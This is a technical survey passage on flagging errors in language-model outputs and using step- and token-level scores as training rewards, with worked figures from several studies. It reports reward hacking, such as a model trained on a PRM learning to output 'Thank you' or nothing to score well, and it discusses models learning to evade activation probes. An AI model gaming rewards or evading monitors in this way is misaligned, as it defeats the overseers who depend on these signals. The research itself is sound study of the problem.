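| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 |

The process-only model gave the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract reports that its reasoning improved. The model's solutions frequently contained contradictions, according to GPT-4o's classification of the errors. Palandye and colleagues suggest that fine-grained rewards can produce reasoning that is plausible locally but inconsistent as a whole.

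The evidence for this is weak. The last column covers only 45 questions and one training run per reward, so the gap between 22% and 40% (10 and 18 solutions) could be chance. The process-only solutions also differed most from the reference length, which gave them more room for contradictions. Their individual steps were not better either, since 64% earned the process reward, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model. The mixed reward's high validity suggests that even a small reward for the final answer may prevent the problem.

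### Requirements on the whole text

If an answer with a 100-word limit runs to 120 words, a left-to-right scorer could flag every word after the 100th, even though the best place to cut may be the first paragraph. An answer that is too short fails only when it ends. An unsuitable tone may come from many words that are harmless individually.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) builds this distinction between global and local requirements into its training data. The method uses a model called a discriminator to score how relevant each token is to a given requirement. A large language model labelled the training data according to these rules:

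| Requirement | Example | Tokens labelled relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to the whole text | A word limit or a tone | All |
| Something must appear, and does | The response starts with "My Answer:" | The required words |
| Something must appear, but doesn't | The response starts with "Answer:" | None |
| Something must not appear, but does | The response contains the banned word "ride" | The banned word |
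| Something must not appear, and doesn't | The response avoids "ride" | None |

Using a banned word is the only one of these violations that has a useful location. A broken word limit involves the entire response, and a missing phrase leaves no text to highlight.

The rules sometimes discard an error's location even when the error occurs at a specific place in the text. In one example, a response had to be in capital letters but switched to lower case partway through a sentence. The discriminator marked every token, although a reader would want only the lower-case words marked. In another, the response had to state that human emissions are the main cause of recent global warming, but it blamed the sun. The discriminator marked the false claim, so a missing statement can have a location if something wrong replaces it.

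The same limits affect training. The method multiplies each token's relevance by +1 if the response meets the requirement and by −1 if it doesn't, then standardises the results within the response. If every token is equally relevant, subtracting the mean leaves every token at 0. A broken word limit or a missing phrase should therefore add nothing to the token rewards, so the model has to learn about such errors from the separate reward for the whole response.

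Even so, adding token rewards raised the share of responses that met every requirement by an average of 2.5 points over the strongest methods that used only whole-response rewards. Part of this gain came from the labelling rules. When the discriminator was trained on labels that only picked out related words, a 4B model met every requirement in 31.0% of its IFBench responses, compared with 34.7% under the full rules. On IFEval, the two were almost equal, at 85.0% and 85.2%. These results measure the trained model's responses, not whether the discriminator marks the same words as a person would.

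### A misreading that shows up many steps later

Suppose a solver misreads "4 pens at $3 each" as "4 pens for $3" and writes "The pens cost $3", "20 − 3 = 17" and "Half of 17 is 8.50". The arithmetic is right, and a reader may notice nothing odd until the final answer. The flag belongs on "The pens cost $3". A left-to-right scorer could put it there because it has the question, but it can't use later signs that something went wrong.

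In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the source of their own errors. In their method, Thought-ICS, a model writes its solution in short, separate steps. If the final answer is wrong, the researchers tell the model so and ask for the step where the error originated, "not just the symptom". The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

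One problem was to find the distance between two parallel lines, which is 7. In step 3, the model chose an unsound method based on projecting one vector onto another, and in step 4 it picked a vector for the projection. It first identified step 4 as the error. In its new attempt, it used the same unsound method with a different vector and was wrong again. The model then identified step 3 as the error, switched to a valid formula and got 7.

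Samanta's group ran the method on eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They call the text before the named step "clean" if it contains no error. Three Claude models provided the reference location, and all agreed in 68% of cases.

When the solution's steps were numbered, 65.5% of the models' choices left a clean prefix. When the models saw the same solution as continuous text and had to quote the error, 47.5% did. But 26.9% of the quotes were unusable, compared with 0.8% of the step numbers. Among usable answers, the clean shares work out to about 65% for quotes and 66% for step numbers, so most of the benefit of numbering came from making the location easier to report. Models with at least 14 billion parameters also became slightly better at finding the source of the error. On the same responses, they placed the error too late 25% of the time with numbered steps and 30% without.

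Checking only that the steps before the named one are free of errors is a lenient test, because always naming step 1 would pass it. Such a clean prefix still matters for correction, since new attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often from one as from a prefix that contained an error. Some of this difference may be because errors are easier to find in easier problems.

The same group found a similar pattern in programming problems in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026). About half of the steps a 7B model chose were at or before the one that Claude Opus 4.5 identified as the error. If the errors were typically halfway through the solution, random choices would do about as well. At least one of four new attempts succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the attempts started from a clean prefix, and in 16.3% when they started from a faulty one.

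### Errors that are later repaired, and steps that build on them

If a solution contains "20 − 12 = 6. Wait, that should be 8", a left-to-right scorer should give the first statement a low score, but it can't raise that score when the correction appears. The low score is useful to a reader who wants to find every false statement, but not to one who only wants to know whether the conclusion is sound.

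Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured how such repairs affect a PRM's verdict. (This is not the Yang group that developed LaSeR.) They used two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no faulty steps and one with errors that later steps corrected. The table shows how often each PRM accepted the solutions as correct.

| PRM | No faulty steps (%) | Repaired errors (%) |
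|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd | 79 | 27 |

The Qwen model may have missed the errors, so the 88% does not show that it understood the repairs. In a separate test of single steps, only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct.

If the solution continues with "Half of 6 is 3" without correcting the subtraction, a left-to-right scorer has the false number in its context, but the correct score for the new step depends on the labelling convention. The most helpful flag would stay on the subtraction and show that the later step depends on it.

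Yang, He and colleagues label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. A language model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training samples. Of the steps the resulting PRM accepted, 85% were correct. The test labels probably favoured this PRM, since the other PRMs had not learned these rules.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses later text to label the original error. Its labelling prompt includes the rest of the solution and an instruction to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix it, even when the final answer is right. This should help with solutions like the 24 in the physics study that contained an error but reached the correct answer. A PRM can learn from these labels even if it has to score new solutions from left to right, without seeing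 the later text.

### ConfFuse: a score for the whole response and its weakest step

One way to catch errors that no step reveals is to judge the whole response as well. ConfFuse, from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, does this for mathematics. (This is not the group that developed BiPRM.) An 8B model reads the complete solution, writes an analysis and gives a confidence *c* that the reasoning is sound. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores each step, and *m* is the lowest of these scores. The combined score is

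0.75*c* + 0.25*m*

and a solution counts as faulty if this is below 0.5.

The whole-solution judge was trained on 55,425 pairs of verdicts. In each pair, the preferred verdict came from a 32B model given the reference solution, and the rejected one was a conflicting verdict from a 0.6B model without the reference solution.

Suppose a solution repairs an early mistake, so that the judge's score *c* is 0.9 and the lowest step score *m* is 0.1. The combined score is 0.70 and the solution passes, though it would fail on *m* alone. With these weights, the PRM can affect the verdict only when *c* is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the judge is wrongly confident and *c* is 0.7, the solution passes even when *m* is 0.

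The table shows F1 for detecting faulty solutions. The training problems came from the same collections as the first test.

| Method | GSM8K and MathQA | ASDiv | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.847 |
| Whole-solution judge alone | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| ConfFuse | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.898 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.883 |

Most of the improvement over the PRM comes from reading the whole solution. Including the weakest step's score adds another 1 to 3 points, though this may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the 0.75 weight using two of the three test sets. With an untrained 8B judge, including the step score made almost no difference on the first test (0.8047 to 0.8050).

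ConfFuse can in principle reject a solution for a contradiction or an early misreading, and accept one that repairs its errors. It could also detect omissions, but the clinical-note results suggest that a general verdict is a poor way to find them. Requirements such as tone would need a judge trained to check them. The tests do not separate these kinds of error and measure only detection. To locate an error, the reader would still have to rely on the lowest-scoring step, which the solution may already have repaired.

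### Flagging two spans together

A flag that links two spans would let the reader compare them directly, without the scorer having to decide which one is wrong. It would suit most of the errors above:

| Error | Spans to link |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The two statements |
| Early misreading | The misread words in the question and the first step that relies on them |
| Repaired error | The false statement and its correction |
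| Correct step from a false one | The step and the false statement |
| Omission | The relevant words in the question or source, and the place where the answer should cover them |

The main drawback of checking pairs of steps is that a 20-step solution has 190 of them. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sound pair, about 85% of sound 20-step solutions would have at least one false flag. If it checked single steps with the same error rate, 18% would. Checking each step only against the earlier steps it relies on would reduce the number of pairs, but the detector would first have to identify those steps correctly.

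Pairs of spans also can't capture every inconsistency. "Ana is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ana" can't all be true, but any two of them can be true together. Pairs also don't help when a response exceeds a word limit or has an unsuitable tone.

### Asking for a written critique

A written critique can describe all of these errors by naming a missing fact, quoting both sides of a contradiction, explaining that an answer is too long, or tracing a wrong result to an early misreading. Writing out the analysis can also improve the verdict. When ConfFuse's whole-solution judge gave only a confidence score, its F1 fell from 0.832 to 0.795 on the first test and from 0.855 to 0.719 on ASDiv.

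Open-ended critique still works poorly for finding omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 7B model reviewed lists of acceptable answers and could remove or add entries. It caught 70.6% of the entries that didn't belong but only 10.0% of the missing ones. It also proposed about two removals and one addition per list that was already correct. A 72B model narrowed the gap only by suggesting many unsupported additions. These reviewers had no extra information, so reviewers that have some might do better.

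Fox and colleagues got better results by breaking the search for omissions into specific checks. Their pipeline lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. Each flag includes the missing fact and how serious the omission is. They also tested giving a model the same procedure in a single prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Intact notes flagged (%) |
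|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that scores the whole note | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| Single prompt with the same procedure | 36.9 | 6.2 |

The single prompt had another advantage over the ordinary judges because it let the model reason before answering. Both new methods still missed most of the omissions, especially when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, some notes left an examination finding out of the examination section but mentioned it in the doctor's conclusions.

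## Do flagged spans help reviewers and training?

A flag can lead a reviewer to an error even if it is one line off, but it won't help a reviewer who has learned to ignore highlights, however exact it is. In experiments with people, flags sometimes saved time and sometimes drew attention away from the rest of the text. Using step and token scores as training rewards has improved models, but some models have learned to score well without solving the problem.

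### Correcting image captions three times as fast

The clearest speed-up comes from TLDR, a detector that Fu and colleagues trained on planted errors in image descriptions. Three annotators corrected one set of model-written captions in which TLDR had marked the suspect words, and another set with at most a verdict on each whole caption. The marks cut the average time per caption from 110.7 seconds to 32.8, and each annotator worked more than three times as fast.

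However, the annotators timed themselves, and the two sets contained different captions. The annotators later cross-checked the corrected captions, but Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the corrections. An annotator could also finish quickly by changing the marked words and skipping the rest, so the test does not show how many errors remained.

### How many errors remain if a reviewer reads only the flags?

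Suppose a 10,000-word report contains 20 errors, and a detector with 75% recall marks 10% of the words. A reviewer who reads only the marked words reads 1,000 words and can find at most 15 errors, so at least five remain. Marking 10% of the words at random would cover about two errors.

A recall of 75% is realistic. In *SHAM-Bench*, a prompted language model's flags overlapped 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the 2,524 missed spans as labelling mistakes, which leaves 909. If those classifications were right and the 7,542 spans the detector found were all real errors, recall was 7,542/(7,542 + 909), or 89%, and about two of the 20 errors would remain.

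Whether flags help also depends on how many errors the reviewer would catch without them. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors in ordinary reading and 60% of those with a flag. With the 75% detector, the expected results are:

| Way of reading | Errors found | Errors remaining |
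|---|---|---|
| Everything, without flags | 6 | 14 |
| Only the flagged text | 9 | 11 |
| Everything, with flags | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Everything, with flags, but half as alert elsewhere | 9.75 | 10.25 |

This reviewer does better with flags in every case. An expert who catches 90% of errors unaided would find 18 of the 20. If flags halved that expert's catch rate on the 5 unflagged errors, the expert would find at most 15 + 0.45 × 5 = 17.25, fewer than without flags.

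### Highlighting tokens in code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks with flawed code from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were predicted to edit. Six other programmers had already corrected the same code, and the predicted edits were the tokens that at least four of them had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

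| Result | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed (%) | 38.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when predicted edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. The speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, because 70% of programmers ran out of time in each of the other conditions, compared with 44% with predicted edits highlighted.

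The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as new variable names. The predicted edits were close to ideal flags because other people had already corrected the same three programs. The study therefore shows that well-placed highlights can help, but it doesn't show that a detector could place them as well in new code.

The published averages give no sign that highlighting predicted edits made programmers neglect the other tokens. With these highlights, programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of correction. The averages imply that the predicted edits covered about 23% of tokens, and programmers without highlights left 53.5% of those unchanged. They must therefore have left about (79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5)/0.77, or 87%, of the other tokens unchanged, the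 same rate as with highlights.

### Do people neglect the text without flags?

Highlighted spans had mixed effects on professional translators. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on a trained detector, the translation model's uncertainty, or corrections that at least two of three other translators had made.

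Sarti and colleagues also compared the highlights with edits by translators who had not seen them, which shows how much of the highlighted text people would have changed anyway. The table uses the highlights based on other translators' corrections. We calculated the rates for unmarked text from the published ratios.

| Share of characters edited | Italian (%) | Dutch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text, translators saw no highlights | 18 | 28 |
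| Marked text, translators saw highlights | 37 | 26 |
| Unmarked text, translators saw no highlights | 3 | 11 |
| Unmarked text, translators saw highlights | 8 | 6 |

With highlights, the Dutch translators edited only about half as much of the unmarked text as they did without them, so they may have neglected it. The Italian translators edited more everywhere. Each condition had only three translators per language, so personal habits could explain much of these differences. Many edits are also matters of taste, so fewer edits don't necessarily mean more missed errors.

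The study also included 13 serious planted errors, such as changed numbers and reversed meanings. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who didn't, but most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster.

The evidence of neglect is stronger in code review. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted problems in small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Some developers started from GPT-4's comments, which identified 42% of the planted problems on average. These developers found a median of 50% of the problems, the same as developers without the comments. They would have reached about 71% if they had also found half of what GPT-4 missed.

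GPT-4 may have found mostly the easy problems that people would have found anyway, which would make 71% too high an expectation. But the developers who started from its comments also commented on fewer distinct lines, 371 compared with 484. Starting from a review didn't save time either, even when the review listed every planted problem. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments.

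Highlights can also give people false confidence in an answer. The method in *HoT* (2025) highlights facts that support a model's answer rather than possible errors. With these highlights, people judged answers about 15 seconds faster, but they correctly judged only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 84% of the right ones. Reviewers might have similar false confidence in text without an error flag.

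### How token scores enter training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses and the training algorithm makes each token more or less likely. The basic update is

change in the model ∝ Σ *Aₜ* ∇ ln π(token *t*)

where π is the probability the model gives the token, and ∇ ln π is the change in the model's parameters that would raise this probability fastest. The advantage *Aₜ* measures how much better the result was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

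If only the final answer earns a reward, every token in a response usually has the same advantage. Training on a wrong answer to the pens problem then makes the correct step "4 × 3 = 12" less likely, along with the incorrect "20 − 12 = 6". Token scores let the algorithm penalise the wrong "6" more than the rest. P2T and Cliff-DPO, described earlier, focus training on particular tokens.

### Why adding up step rewards invites padding

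Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, so adding steps that look good can increase a response's reward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, a method that instead credits each step with the lowest reward from that step onwards, except that steps after the lowest-scoring one get no credit or blame.

Suppose a PRM with positive and negative scores rates the pens response as follows:

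| Step | Reward | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 2 (the error) | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model adds three true but useless opening lines, each with a reward of 0.9, the sum of the response's rewards rises from −0.3 to 2.4. All three lines get positive credit, so training makes them more likely, even though the answer is still wrong. The minimum reward stays at −0.7. In practice, PURE uses the soft minimum described earlier.

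Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a PRM trained on human step labels. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed at training step 25 because the sum favoured reasoning steps that discussed how to approach a problem over those that tried to solve it. By training step 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

| Training reward | Average on five tests |
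|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 48.3 |
| PRM, minimum | 48.3 |
| PRM, minimum, plus correct answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

Almost all of the combined reward's advantage over the PRM alone comes from AMC23, where it scored 82.5 against 60.0. On the other four tests, the combined reward averaged 46.0 and the PRM alone averaged 45.4. Cheng and colleagues report an overall average of 49.3 for the PRM alone, but its five scores average 48.3.

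### Rewards for factual claims

Padding is also a risk in factual writing. *BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) uses a language model to compare each claim with source documents and find the few tokens that make it false. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for example, only "11.4%" might be false. In the paper's financial test, false tokens averaged 2.8% of a response.

Each false token gets an advantage of −1. The tokens of supported claims split a positive total equal in size to the penalties, and all other tokens get 0. In a response with four false tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets 4/40, or +0.1. If the model pads the response to 400 supported tokens, the total is still 4, so each gets +0.01. Penalties alone could teach the model to say less, and a fixed reward for every supported token could encourage padding. The method produced the most faithful responses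 in all six combinations of model and test, beating the best alternative by an average of 3.1 points.

Looking up every claim is slow, so *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a sentence according to how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. (This is not the Fan group that created AgentProcessBench.) The reward rises from −0.2 for no matches to +0.1 for 20 or more. In a check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with no matches were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20.

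This reward can be high for a false sentence about a familiar pair of names. "Einstein was born in Princeton" could score well because Einstein lived there and the count does not reflect how the two names are related. Fan and colleagues therefore also reward correct final answers. Across two Qwen models, the method averaged 35.5% on factual questions, compared with 32.0% for the best alternative, and took less than a fifth of the training time. The reasoning improved less. For a small Llama model, the share of supported facts rose from 83.7% to 85.0%.

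*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) uses implicit rewards instead of a fact-checker. In responses that people rejected, it penalises tokens that training has made unusually likely. This raised the win rate on a test of general instructions by 10.6% relative to ordinary preference training.

### Rewards from a model's internal features

Probes like those that flagged invented details can also supply training rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When the probes flag a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and that score is part of the reward. Computing these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the judge.

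The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. Another 13 came from successful corrections and retractions, and 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the response more accurate. The same monitor and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit did not require training.

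The monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of its flags were right. The model corrected or retracted 58% of the false claims that the monitor caught, or about 32% of all false claims.

### Learning to score well instead of being right

A model trained on a detector's scores may learn to write errors that the detector misses. PURE measured an example. Its minimum rule removes the reward for padding but favors very short responses, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. At training step 270 with the PRM alone, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

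The PRM processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every run that used only the PRM. Adding correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable in the main experiment. But when they doubled the PRM's rewards in another run, training collapsed within five updates. The answer checker had accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, and the PRM had not learned to penalise repetition.

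A model judged by its own activations could learn to change those activations without changing its text. Prasad and colleagues limited this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could affect the score only through its text. The reward also depended on whether the text was readable and on topic. The trained model made about as many claims per response as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not just learned to say less. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so errors that Gemini consistently misses would not show up in the results. Prasad and colleagues also caution that longer training might teach a model to evade the probes.

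Training on flags can also make those flags less useful to reviewers, even if the model never learns to fool the detector. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a detector flags 75 of them. If training removes 60 of the flagged errors and none of the others, 40 errors remain and the detector flags only 15. Its recall has fallen from 75% to 38%, and a reviewer who reads only the flags still misses 25 errors. Developers therefore need to measure recall again after training, or give reviewers a detector that was not used in the reward. Prasad and colleagues used separate probes to flag claims and to score the corrections.
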